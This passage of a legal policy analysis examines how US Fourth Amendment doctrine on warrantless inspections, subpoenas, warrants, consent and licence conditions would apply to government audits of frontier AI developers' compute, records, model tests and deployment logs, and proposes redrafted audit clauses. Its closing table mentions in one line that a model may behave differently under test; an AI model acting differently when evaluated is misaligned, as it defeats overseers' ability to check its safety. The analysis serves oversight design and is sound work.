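1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspecting without a warrant is necessary to further the regulatory scheme.
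3. The inspection programme is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that the search is lawful and how far it may go, and it must limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The junkyard law met all three conditions. Car theft was a serious problem, and dismantlers were a market for stolen cars. Stolen parts pass through a yard quickly, so inspectors had to come often and without warning. The statute gave owners notice that inspections would be regular. It limited them to business hours, to vehicle dismantlers and similar trades, and to the records, vehicles and parts covered by the law. The U.S. Supreme Court saw no constitutional problem with using police officers as inspectors, even though they could arrest people for other crimes.

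Justice Brennan dissented, joined by Justice Marshall and, except for the last part, by Justice O'Connor. Brennan doubted that junkyards were closely regulated, but he also thought the statute a poor substitute for a warrant. It set no minimum or maximum number of visits and gave officers no rule for choosing yards. They could have visited one yard every day during business hours and never visited the one next door.

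In the part of his dissent that O'Connor did not join, Brennan argued that this search could not have served the regulations. Once Burger admitted that he had no records, the officers had proved the violation and had nothing to compare the cars with. Their only reason to copy identification numbers was then to find stolen property. Blackmun answered that a state may address car theft through both regulation and criminal law, and that an inspection does not become unlawful because it also uncovers a crime.

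Brennan made the stronger argument about discretion. Blackmun conceded in a footnote that limits on the number of visits are relevant, though not decisive. In 1992 New York's highest court struck down the same junkyard law under the state's own constitution because the law did not meaningfully limit officers' discretion. A federal audit statute has to meet only the federal standard, but a state audit law may also have to meet a stricter state standard.

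### Whether a warrant would defeat the inspection

The hotel ordinance in *Los Angeles v. Patel* failed the second condition as well as the threshold question. Los Angeles argued that hotel operators would falsify their registers if they had time to seek review. The Supreme Court replied that police could preserve surprise by getting a warrant *ex parte*, without telling the operator. Justice Scalia, dissenting, accused the majority of adding a "least-restrictive-means test", which requires the government to use the least intrusive method that works.

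Frank Thompson, a Maine lobsterman, objected to a government tracker on his boat. Building on Scalia's remark, he argued that Maine could protect its lobsters with less tracking, for instance by recording boats' positions less often. The First Circuit held in *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025) that he had misread the condition. The government has to show that it needs to search without a warrant, and less frequent tracking would still be a warrantless search. Its method of searching need only reasonably serve its purpose.

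On this reading, a developer should argue that the agency could seek a warrant, because it gains little by arguing that the agency could copy fewer records. The Tenth Circuit's kennel decision would help the developer, because the First Circuit reads that decision as requiring proof that only warrantless inspections can enforce the rules effectively.

The government would struggle to prove that warrantless inspections are necessary under the sample power. A large training run lasts for weeks, which leaves time to get a warrant, whereas a stolen car door can leave a junkyard in an afternoon. An agency that gets its warrant *ex parte* also keeps the advantage of surprise.

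The cases are not entirely consistent, however. In *United States v. Biswell* and *Burger*, the Supreme Court accepted the need for surprise as enough reason to dispense with warrants, although officers could have obtained *ex parte* warrants there too. A government lawyer would rely on those two cases and treat the passage in *Patel* as an alternative ground in a case about hotels. A court that follows *Patel* closely will ask why a surprise visit with a warrant is not enough for AI inspectors.

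### Whom, when, how often and for what

A warrant stops an inspector from choosing targets arbitrarily or searching anything they like. A statute can do the same if it specifies whom inspectors may visit, when and how often, and what they may examine.

The best rule for whom to inspect is to include everyone in a defined group. The mine-safety law in *Donovan v. Dewey* required inspections of every mine, so no inspector could single out an unpopular owner. In *Patel*, officers could choose which hotels to search and in what circumstances, and the Supreme Court found no standard comparable to the fixed number of mine visits in *Dewey* or the "regular" inspections in *Burger*.

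Inspection schemes usually meet the requirement to limit timing by restricting inspections to business hours, but this does not suit every trade. Courts have upheld truck inspections at any hour because trucks run all night, and a daytime limit would encourage drivers who are hiding violations to travel at night. The First Circuit allows a scheme to omit time limits if they would make inspections unworkable. Training runs also continue all night, which helps to justify automatic logging at all hours. It is a weaker reason for letting an inspector into the building at night, because the inspector could examine the same chips during the day.

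A New York law effectively required landlords to accept tenants with federal rent vouchers, and the voucher programme required inspections of the flats at least every two years. In March 2026, the New York Appellate Division, Third Department, held in *People of the State of New York v Commons West, LLC* that the inspections lacked adequate limits on frequency and scope. The rules set no maximum number of visits, and landlords had to sign a contract giving officials "full and free access" to premises and relevant records.

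Brand (2026), in *New York’s highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters*, reports that the state's top court reversed that decision on 23 November and that Chief Judge Wilson called the landlords' theory "extraordinary and unprecedented". The March opinion is now mainly useful for showing what a developer's lawyers would attack. The sample power has the same gaps, and it lacks even a minimum schedule.

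### New York's cannabis inspections

New York legalised cannabis sales in 2021 and authorised a state agency, the Office of Cannabis Management, to inspect the shops. In 2024 officials searched several businesses licensed to sell hemp, a form of cannabis with too little of the active ingredient to intoxicate most users. At Brecken Gold in Manhattan, 15 to 20 armed officers in police jackets and bulletproof vests confronted a single clerk. They searched the basement and locked cabinets and took goods the shop valued at $100,000. The inspector judged the products by their packaging, although certificates describing their contents were on the shelf behind them.

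Five businesses sued in the New York Supreme Court, Albany County, which is a trial court despite its name. In *Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Bd* (2025), Judge Marcelle found that the scheme probably failed the third *Burger* condition because nothing in the statute limited the timing or scope of the agency's searches or its officers' discretion, and the agency cited no regulation that did. He also thought the officials were looking for contraband rather than regulatory violations, and observed that inspectors from other departments come with clipboards, forms and pens. His order stopped warrantless searches of the shops but let up to two inspectors, normally unarmed, carry out reasonable inspections of the retail space.

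An appeals court reversed him on 11 June 2026 and lifted the injunction. In the New York Appellate Division, Third Department's *Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Board* (2026), Justice Corcoran read the statute together with the agency's regulations and found enough limits:

- Inspectors could visit only defined places, and local officials only during business hours.
- The regulations listed the products and records they could examine.
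- They could not break into locked areas.
- A shop that refused to cooperate received a citation and then a hearing, whereas the hotel operators in *Patel* risked arrest on the spot.

The shops also challenged the law as a whole, so they had to show that officials could never apply it constitutionally. Their complaints about particular raids had to go through the agency's hearings first. The shops did not seriously dispute the first two *Burger* conditions, so the decision gives little guidance on when warrantless inspections are necessary.

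Robert Marx, the shops' lawyer, said that the ruling "gets the doctrine backwards". According to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches* (2026), he argued that the exception exists for regulatory compliance and should not let the government avoid the Constitution in criminal enforcement. What happened in the shops gives his argument some support, but the appeals court was judging the scheme as written. A developer could face the same difficulty if Congress wrote a careful audit law and inspectors then ignored it.

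The sample power would do worse than the cannabis law, because its text omits limits and no regulations supply them. Congress could tell an agency to write such regulations, and the appeals court's approach suggests that they would count. Putting the main limits in the statute would be safer, since Marcelle insisted on statutory limits and another court might agree with him.

### Automatic logs in trucks and boats

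The cases so far involve people entering a building. A compute audit could instead rely on software that records how heavily a developer's chips are used, and federal courts have considered comparable devices in three appeals.

| | Trucks | Charter fishing boats | Lobster boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association* (Seventh Circuit, 2016) | *Mexican Gulf Fishing* (Fifth Circuit, 2023) | *Thompson v. Wilson* (First Circuit, 2025) |
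| What the device records | Driving time, engine use, mileage and approximate location | Location | Time and location |
| How often it records location | About hourly while the truck is moving | At least hourly | Every minute while moving, every six hours in dock |
| Was the trade closely regulated? | Yes | No | The lobstermen conceded it |
| Result | Upheld | Set aside | Upheld |

Federal rules limit how long truck drivers may work without rest. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to lie, and Congress told the Department of Transportation to require electronic logs instead. The Seventh Circuit upheld the requirement under the *Burger* conditions. The ruling is the nearest precedent for a compute log, because the electronic log replaces a record that the business already had to keep and measures what the law limits.

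The charter-boat case is less of a defeat for monitoring than it looks. The Fifth Circuit thought the tracking rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment, but set it aside on administrative-law grounds, including that the agency lacked statutory authority and failed to address boat owners' privacy objections. An AI agency could avoid both problems if Congress clearly authorised the log and the agency answered developers' objections before adopting it.

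Maine's tracking rule covers lobstermen who hold federal permits and carries out a plan that Atlantic states agreed on. According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition*, officials needed better data to estimate lobster stocks, protect threatened species, settle competing claims to the sea and find fishing gear to inspect. They chose to record each boat's location once a minute to distinguish boats that are fishing from those only passing through. State law keeps the data confidential.

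The First Circuit upheld the rule in November 2025. On necessity, it reasoned that self-reporting, or letting lobstermen switch their trackers on and off, could distort the data. On discretion, it pointed out that an automatic device leaves no room for judgement calls and treats every permit holder alike. The tracker runs whenever the boat is in the water, but that is where the lobster fishing takes place, and it records only time and position, not what happens on board.

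This reasoning would help an agency that wanted a compute log, but the concessions in the case limit its value. Maine conceded that tracking was a search. The lobstermen conceded that theirs was a closely regulated industry, and the judges refused to let Thompson withdraw that concession on appeal. Both sides agreed that the state had a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and Thompson never argued that Maine could do without warrantless searches. An AI developer would dispute both that its industry is closely regulated and that warrantless searches are necessary, so a court could accept the whole opinion and still rule against the agency.

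The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* argues against the tracker. Thompson can't switch the tracker off after work, so it records his personal trips, such as taking a relative to the mainland, and the government may keep the results indefinitely. A log confined to a training cluster would avoid most of this, since people rarely use 100,000 chips for personal purposes. But it could still reveal unrelated projects if it recorded every job on the machines.

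Thompson asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, this time arguing that the tracker was a physical trespass. The Office of the Maine Attorney General replied that he had not made that argument in the First Circuit. On 5 October 2026, the Court declined to hear the case. That leaves the judgment in place but does not mean the justices agree with it.

### What self-reporting misses, and what surprise would add

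Supporters of surprise audits can point to recent evidence that developers' own reports are incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with a private version of the same report, in which the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

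METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

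This is good evidence that a self-report can leave the wrong impression even when all its numbers are correct. It is much weaker evidence that inspectors need to arrive unannounced, because Anthropic gave METR the document that exposed the problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. An inspector making an unannounced one-day visit probably would not have learned as much.

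The redactions show a weakness in voluntary access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers unable to check most of the reasoning. A government inspector might be able to see the evidence without publishing it. But this supports a legal right to see records, which a judge could enforce.

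Some failures go unreported because the company has not noticed them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses. A surprise visit would have found the gap only if inspectors had happened to test that safeguard. Continuous monitoring would have been more likely to find it, but only if someone had designed the monitoring to look for such a gap.

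Surprise is most useful against deliberate concealment, such as moving a secret project off a developer's machines before inspectors arrive. METR's work provides little evidence of how common that is, because METR examined a company that had invited it in. To show that surprise is necessary, a legislator would need different evidence, such as a case in which a developer altered its job logs after receiving notice of an audit. Even then, the legislator would have to explain why an *ex parte* warrant would not be enough.

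### The four clauses under the conditions

The government should have little trouble meeting the first *Burger* condition, because preventing catastrophic accidents and attacks is at least as substantial an interest as preventing car theft. The other two conditions are harder to meet.

| Clause | Why might inspectors need to act without a judge? | What does the clause leave them free to decide? |
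|---|---|---|
| (a) Entry | To see the machines before staff can change what is running | Which site, how often, at what hour, and where to go inside |
| (b) Records | To get figures that the developer cannot edit first | Which records count, and how many to copy |
| (c) Tests | To stop the developer from substituting a safer model | Which tests to run, how long they take, and whether to examine the weights |
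| (d) Deployment logs | To find misuse before the developer deletes old logs | Whose conversations to read, and for what purpose |

Clause (a) has the worst problem with discretion. An agency could enter one company's data centre every night and never inspect that company's closest rival. If the first company's chief executive had just criticised the president, nothing in the clause would help a court tell a safety inspection from a reprisal.

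Clause (c) is weak on necessity because an agency that knows the planned release date has time to get a warrant. A schedule, such as one test period before each release with a published list of tests, would settle much of the discretion problem. Clause (d) is the weakest overall. It raises the separate question of users' rights, and it conflicts with the reasoning in *Thompson* because the judges relied on the tracker not recording everything done aboard, while a conversation log records nearly everything a user does with the model.

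Clause (b) is the best candidate for revision, since a compute audit needs only a few numbers, which software can collect in the same way from every developer.

### A records clause that might pass

An invented replacement for clause (b) could read as follows:

1. A developer that plans a training run above 10^26 operations shall notify the agency 30 days before it starts, and shall run an approved logging program on every machine used for the run.
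2. Once an hour, the program shall record how many chips are working on the run and how many operations they have performed since the last reading. It shall not record code, training data, model weights or users' information.
3. The program shall send its readings to the agency every Friday and shall stop when the run ends.
4. Two inspectors shall visit each site once during the run, without notice, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The agency shall choose the date by a random draw from the working days in the planned run.
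5. The inspectors may count chips, read electricity meters and check that the logging program is working. They may not open or copy other files.
6. If the developer refuses entry, the inspectors shall leave. The agency may ask a court to order the visit, and the developer shall owe no penalty for refusing unless it disobeys the order.
7. The agency shall use the readings only to check the developer's compute reports, shall keep them confidential, and shall delete them after two years.

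The hourly readings would be enough for the arithmetic. For the 29-day run in the earlier example, one reading should show:

10^5 × 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^23 operations

After about 694 such readings, the total reaches 10^26. The agency can confirm that the run has crossed the threshold without seeing the developer's code. Readings every second would add little to that calculation but might reveal more about how the developer trains its models.

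The new clause resolves the four questions about discretion by covering every developer above the threshold, setting one visit per site per run, fixing the hours, and listing what inspectors may examine. Paragraph 6 takes its rule on refusals from the mine-safety law in *Dewey*. Paragraphs 2 and 7 address the objections to Maine's tracker by keeping unrelated activity out of the log and setting a deletion date.

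The log would still omit training on machines the developer had not declared. The meter readings in paragraph 5 offer a partial check, because a site that uses twice as much power as its logged chips need is probably running work that isn't in the log. The inspectors could not search for that work under this clause, but the discrepancy might help them get a warrant.

A court that followed *Thompson* might well uphold the logging duty, if it accepted frontier AI as closely regulated. The visit in paragraph 4 is more vulnerable. The agency will know the date weeks ahead, so it has time to seek a warrant, and a developer can defeat the surprise anyway by refusing entry. Congress should therefore provide that the logging duty survives if a court strikes down the visits.

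Even the log has a weakness that was not tested in *Thompson*. No agency could sensibly ask a judge to approve 694 readings one at a time, but it could ask for a single order covering the whole run. Thompson never made the equivalent argument about his boat, but a developer almost certainly would. The government would then have to explain why applying once a month, to a judge who needs no evidence of wrongdoing, would stop the log from working.

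## Drafting audit access that does not rest on reduced privacy

If a court refused to treat frontier AI as closely regulated, it would probably reject even the revised records clause. A drafter can avoid that risk by using procedures that work for any business, however lightly regulated. The times below are estimates because they depend on the judge and on how hard the developer resists.

| Route | Procedure | Speed | Surprise? | How it fails |
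|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required report | Every developer files set figures at set times | Follows the filing schedule | No | The developer lies, or the form asks for too much |
| Administrative subpoena | The agency demands named records in writing | Days, or months if the developer objects | No | The demand is vague, or the developer alters the records first |
| On-the-spot demand with precompliance review | An official asks for records, and the developer can object before facing a penalty | Minutes, or days if the developer objects | Partly | Penalties start before anyone neutral has ruled |
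| Administrative warrant without notice | A judge approves the visit, then inspectors arrive | Hours to weeks | Yes | The judge finds the request too broad or aimed at crime |
| Consent | The developer agrees to an inspection | Immediate | Only if the developer allows it | Official pressure makes the consent involuntary |
| Licence condition | The developer supplies evidence with its application | Depends on the tests | No | The condition demands more than the decision requires |

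### Reports that every developer files

Congress can require companies to record and report information, so that an agency does not have to enter their premises to get it. The leading case is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Treasury rules required banks to keep copies of many cheques above $100 and to report cash transactions above $10,000, along with the name, address, occupation and social security number of the person making the transaction. Banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union sued.

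The U.S. Supreme Court treated keeping records and reporting to the government as separate questions. It held that requiring banks to keep copies did not violate the Fourth Amendment, because officials could see them only through existing legal process. The reports went straight to the government, but the Court also rejected the banks' challenge to them, because the rules clearly described and limited the information required and Congress had good reason to think that criminals misused large cash transactions. It didn't matter that banks had to collect some details only because the government wanted them.

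The Eleventh Circuit (2025) relied on *Shultz* to uphold the Corporate Transparency Act, which makes many companies tell the Treasury who owns them. The court stressed that the duty is uniform and leaves officials no discretion about whom it covers. It also pointed to the Act's privacy safeguards, which limit which agencies can see the data and require regular audits of how the Treasury uses it.

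Other judges have disagreed. In March 2025, Judge Jonker of Michigan held that the same duty violated the Fourth Amendment (Bloomberg Government, *Beneficial Ownership Reports Deemed Unreasonable Search by Judge*, 2025). The Supreme Court turned down two petitions about the Act on the first day of its 2026 term (MLex, *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*). The Eleventh Circuit's decision therefore stands, but it does not bind courts in other circuits.

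A compute report could be even simpler than a bank's. Before a run, the developer would file the site, the number of chips, the planned start date and the planned number of operations. During the run, it would file a weekly total. For the 29-day run in the earlier example, a full week should show:

168 hours × 1.44 × 10^23 = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

The running total would pass 10^26 in the fifth weekly report. Five figures would thus establish the same fact as 694 hourly readings.

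A developer that counts operations with its own software and files the totals is in much the same position as the banks in *Shultz*. If the agency installs its own program on the developer's machines, the developer can argue that the installation is a physical intrusion under *United States v. Jones*. The revised records clause required an agency-approved program that sent its readings automatically, so a drafter who wants to rely on *Shultz* should replace that requirement with a published counting standard and a duty to report. No court has applied *Shultz* to compute, but the comparison is fairly close.

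Reports about users would be much riskier. Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, agreed with the result in *Shultz* only because the Treasury had asked for so little, and without them the Court's opinion would have had only four of nine votes. Powell wrote that a significant extension of the reports would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions", since financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. A weekly file of conversations would reveal all of these, unlike a weekly count of operations.

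Reports also help an agency learn which companies to investigate. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines a 2025 federal bill that would let regulators request a developer's code, data and model weights. Regulators would already have to know which companies to investigate, but outsiders see no sign of a model that only the developer's staff use. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem, in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". A duty to register every run above the threshold gets that information from honest developers, but to find dishonest ones, the agency has to compare the reports with other companies' records of chips and electricity.

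### Written demands for records

An agency that doubts a report can issue an administrative subpoena. The standard comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had obtained a court decree enforcing its order against salt companies and later demanded detailed compliance reports. The companies objected that the Commission had not accused them of anything and was on a "fishing expedition".

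The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the demand was a fishing expedition, as they claimed, and upheld it anyway. It compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a violation or simply because it wants assurance that there isn't one. The Court's test, which it later quoted in *Shultz*, is far easier to meet than probable cause. A demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is "not too indefinite", and the information is "reasonably relevant".

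*Morton Salt* does rely on a kind of reduced privacy, because the Court wrote that corporations "can claim no equality with individuals" in their right to privacy. But that reasoning applies to every corporation, so the government does not need to show that AI is specially regulated.

A subpoena for training records would work as follows:

1. The agency names the records, explains their relevance and sets a deadline.
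2. The developer produces them or objects.
3. If the developer refuses, the agency asks a court to enforce the demand, and a judge applies the *Morton Salt* test.
4. The developer faces a penalty only if it disobeys the judge.

A demand for "all records concerning training" is open to objection at step 2, while one for the job logs, chip inventory and electricity bills of a single named site over 29 days is much harder to resist. The agency could probably justify a demand for weights if it had a question it could answer only by examining them, but relevance would be harder to show if it were just generally curious about the model.

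The main weakness of a subpoena is that a determined developer could contest it for longer than a training run lasts. The developer also learns from the subpoena what officials are looking for. The agency should therefore serve a preservation order with it, although the order cannot recover files the developer has already deleted.

### What precompliance review requires

A drafter may want inspectors to ask for records in person. *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court's decision on hotel registers, shows how to add precompliance review to such a demand, so that the company has the chance of a neutral ruling before any penalty.

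This requirement is modest because a hearing takes place only if the business objects, and the decision-maker can be an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes within an agency. The hotel owners accepted that an officer in the field could fill in a simple subpoena form without probable cause. An operator who suspected an improper motive could then ask the decision-maker to quash, or cancel, the subpoena before the search. The Court cited a 2002 Department of Justice count of about 335 federal powers to issue administrative subpoenas, which suggests that agencies can work under this procedure.

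If an officer reasonably suspects that a hotel will tamper with its register, the Court added, the officer can guard it until the hearing, which "ought not take long". An AI inspector can't guard a database by standing next to it, because an engineer could alter it from another city. The closest equivalent would be a sealed copy:

- An inspector who has specific reasons to expect tampering may order the developer to copy the disputed records onto an encrypted drive.
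- The developer keeps the decryption key, and the hearing officer keeps the drive.
- Nobody from the agency may read the copy unless the hearing officer rules for the agency.
- If the agency loses, or no hearing takes place within five working days, the hearing officer returns the drive.

A developer might argue that taking the copy is a seizure. That argument has some force, especially after Justice Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie*, but the Court allowed officers to hold a hotel's register on the same grounds. The developer can also still use the original. The weakest point of the sealed copy approach is that it requires reasonable suspicion, and an inspector on a routine visit will usually have no reason to expect tampering.

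Fines can defeat the procedure if they accrue while the hearing officer considers a developer's objection. Few companies would dare to object if they owed $1 million for every day they withheld records. The statute should start any penalty only after the developer has lost its objection and then disobeyed the order.

### Warrants the developer does not see coming

An agency that needs surprise can ask for an administrative warrant *ex parte*, as *Patel* allows. The agency would show a judge its published plan for choosing sites, explain how it led to this site, and list the areas and records it wants to inspect. Inspectors would then arrive with the warrant, and the engineer could read in it who they are and what they may see.

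The Texas immigration case shows how such an application can fail. Agents had asked to search any locked room at a business for workers without lawful status. Judge Edison found the search criminal in nature and also objected to its breadth, because "no warrant can authorize the search of everything or everyone in sight". According to Inside Privacy, he also wondered whether the government wanted an administrative warrant to avoid the precision that a criminal one requires. An application to inspect "all systems used in model development" would also deserve to be rejected as too broad.

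The government applied in that case on 7 May 2025 and lost on 27 May. A wait of twenty days would take up more than two-thirds of a 29-day training run. That application raised a hard legal question, and one made on a standard form listing chips, meters and job logs should take much less time. Still, an agency that wants to visit in the second week of a run should apply before the run begins, which the advance report makes possible.

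The statute must also cover a developer's refusal to obey the warrant. After *Colonnade*, a drafter should not assume that a power to inspect includes a power to enter by force. A clause could direct inspectors to leave and ask the judge for an immediate contempt order, or let marshals force entry if the judge has authorised it.

### How Congress fitted chemical inspections to the Fourth Amendment

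Congress faced a similar problem in 1998. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants, but American plant owners never signed the treaty. In the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, Congress required officials to ask for the owner's consent first, rather than arguing that chemical companies had given up their privacy. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner does, the type of inspection determines which warrant officials need.

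| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for it | To check a declared site against its declarations | Another country in the treaty asks for it |
| Notice to the U.S. government | 24 to 120 hours, depending on the chemicals | 12 hours |
| Maximum length | 24 or 96 hours at most types of site | 84 hours |
| If the owner refuses | Administrative warrant | Criminal search warrant, based on probable cause |

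For a routine inspection, the government gives the judge a sworn statement covering the purpose of the visit, the areas and documents involved, the dates, and how the inspectors chose the site. For one class of plant, treaty officials choose sites at random, using software that accounts for geography and what they know about each site. If the statement includes all the required information, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant.

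That command makes the procedure fast, but it leaves the judge little room to question the plan itself. Justice Clark's worry that judges would sign warrants as a matter of course applies here. An AI statute could keep the list but let the judge refuse a visit that serves no regulatory purpose.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the inspections, and its *Part 716* gives an owner four hours to consent to a routine inspection before officials seek a warrant. For one middle category of plant, the inspectors must announce a visit 48 hours ahead, and the government should tell the owner within six hours of that announcement. If the government takes all six hours and the owner takes all four, officials still have about 38 hours to get the warrant. For challenge inspections, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same four-hour limit, after which BIS would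 help the Department of Justice seek a criminal warrant.

Congress also barred inspectors from examining research, pricing, personnel or financial data unless the treaty requires it, according to the U.S. Code. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace-safety agency may not join the inspection team, presumably so that a treaty visit does not become a search for other violations. But an FBI agent must join the team, which somewhat weakens that separation. An AI statute should keep criminal investigators out of routine audits.

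The chemical Act has two features that a drafter should not copy without changes. One section makes it unlawful to refuse an inspection "authorized by this chapter", although another lets the owner refuse consent for no reason. The sensible reading is that the offence covers only an owner who defies a warrant, and an AI statute should say so. The Act also requires written notice to the owner before every inspection, so the owner already knows that inspectors are coming when the warrant hearing takes place without them. Advance notice may do more harm at a data centre, where staff can delete a log in seconds, than at a chemical plant, where equipment and residues are hard to remove in two days.

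The Act has limited value as a precedent because Congress chose to require those warrants, and no court ruled that the Fourth Amendment required them. But Congress accepted a judge's involvement in chemical weapons inspections, which undercuts any claim that high-stakes technical inspections cannot work that way.

### Consent under pressure

Consent is the quickest route, and hotel operators often gave it to police, as the Court noted in *Patel*. But it must be voluntary. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the Supreme Court told judges to consider all the circumstances in deciding whether officials had coerced the person who agreed. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), a woman let officers into her house after they told her they had a search warrant. The Court held that she did not consent because she had only given in to a claim of lawful authority. Likewise, a developer has not consented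 if a guard opens the gate after an inspector says the sample power requires it.

Pressure from federal officials is harder to classify. Suppose they hint that a developer's next model will face export controls unless testers can enter its data centre. The company has lawyers and time to think, so its agreement looks more voluntary than a person's would with police at the door, but it may also stand to lose its main product. A court would probably look at how the threat relates to the request. An offer to lift a restriction once tests show that the model is safe resembles ordinary regulation, while a threat to block an unrelated product looks much more like coercion.

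To make consent more reliable, a statute should require a written form that names the rooms, records and dates, let the developer withdraw consent, and forbid officials to punish a refusal. The chemical rules contain a useful protection of this kind. A plant may be subject to an agreement on how its site will be inspected, but BIS states that the agreement does not limit the owner's right to refuse a particular visit.

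A developer that agrees to an audit can waive only its own rights, so it probably cannot consent to a search of its users' conversations or of another company's work on the same machines.

### Whether a licence can require consent to searches

A licensing law might let developers release advanced models only if they agree to inspections at any time. The government would argue that nobody has to apply, and that a company accepting the benefits of a licence also accepts its burdens. *United States v. Biswell*, the gun-dealer case, and *Wyman v. James* (1971) give this argument some support. In *Wyman*, the Supreme Court let New York end a mother's welfare payments after she refused a caseworker's home visit, emphasising that she lost a benefit and faced no criminal charge for refusing.

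Developers would answer with the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. Judge Vratil's order in the Kansas kennel case applied that limit to a business licence. Developers have the better argument against a blanket condition. If the government could make consent to any search a condition of a licence, Congress could have avoided the warrant requirement in *Barlow's* by licensing every employer. *Biswell* involved a trade the Court accepted as closely regulated, so it gives the government little support outside that category, and *Wyman* concerned a public benefit rather than permission to run a private business.

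A narrower condition is legally much safer. Under the Supreme Court's building-permit cases, *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), officials can demand property rights in return for a permit only if the demand is connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. Those cases are about taking property, but a court could apply similar reasoning to audits. An agency deciding whether a model is safe to release has an obvious reason to test that model, but a much weaker reason to demand access to every later training run.

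The agency should therefore treat a developer's refusal to allow the tests like any other gap in an application. It cannot approve that model, but it may not fine the developer or suspend its other licences. A court might still ask whether the agency needs each test.

The licence would also have to survive other objections. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, and that courts would probably allow a scheme requiring approval before release. It adds that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could act, and that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. A statute could reduce the delay by setting a deadline for each decision.

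### Information requests and model access in the EU

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission considerable access but no power to enter data centres. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the technical documents the Act requires it to keep and any further information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline.

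Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The office can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Kwon and Casper note that the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use Articles 91 and 92 from 2 August 2026.

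No judge approves either kind of request beforehand. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider a chance to respond to its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. EU courts can also annul binding decisions by the Commission, but a provider might have to argue that a mere request counts as one.

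An American drafter could borrow the Commission's sequence, in which officials ask for documents first and seek access to the model only if they need more. But the drafter would have to give the provider a neutral hearing before any penalty, as *Patel* requires. The Commission both makes the request and sets the fine, so the provider may not get a neutral hearing until a court reviews the fine.

The EU system also depends on what providers disclose. Kwon and Casper point out that detailed model reports are due when a provider places a model on the market, while the main document for an internal system is a high-level safety framework. To cover training, an American statute should start the reporting duty when the training run begins.

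### The sample power, redrafted

The table assumes that Congress gives an agency clear authority, creates a licence for releasing models above the threshold, and requires developers to register training runs. All delays are estimates.

| Clause | Access | Route | Judge's role | Likely delay | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Entry | One unannounced visit per run to count chips and read meters | Administrative warrant, without notice | Approves the site, areas and dates beforehand | One or two days for a standard application | The visit misses undeclared sites |
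| (b) Compute totals | Weekly count of operations | Required report | Hears any challenge to the duty | Up to a week | The developer files false figures |
| (b) Other training records | Named job logs, inventories and bills | Subpoena and preservation order | Rules on objections before any penalty | Days, or months if contested | The developer deletes files before the order arrives |
| (c) Queries | Published tests of the model before release | Licence condition | Reviews a refusal to license | About two weeks of testing | A court finds the tests excessive, or the model behaves differently under test |
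| (c) Weights | Examination at the developer's site to answer a stated question | Administrative warrant | Decides whether queries would be enough | Several days | Somebody leaks or steals the weights |
| (d) Counts from logs | Monthly totals of blocked requests and similar events | Required report | Hears any challenge to the duty | Up to a month | The categories miss new kinds of misuse |
| (d) Conversations | Exchanges of named accounts, or exchanges described very narrowly | Criminal search warrant, based on probable cause | Approves the search, and separately approves any step from unnamed text to a person's name | Hours to days once officials have evidence | Misuse that leaves no evidence elsewhere stays hidden |

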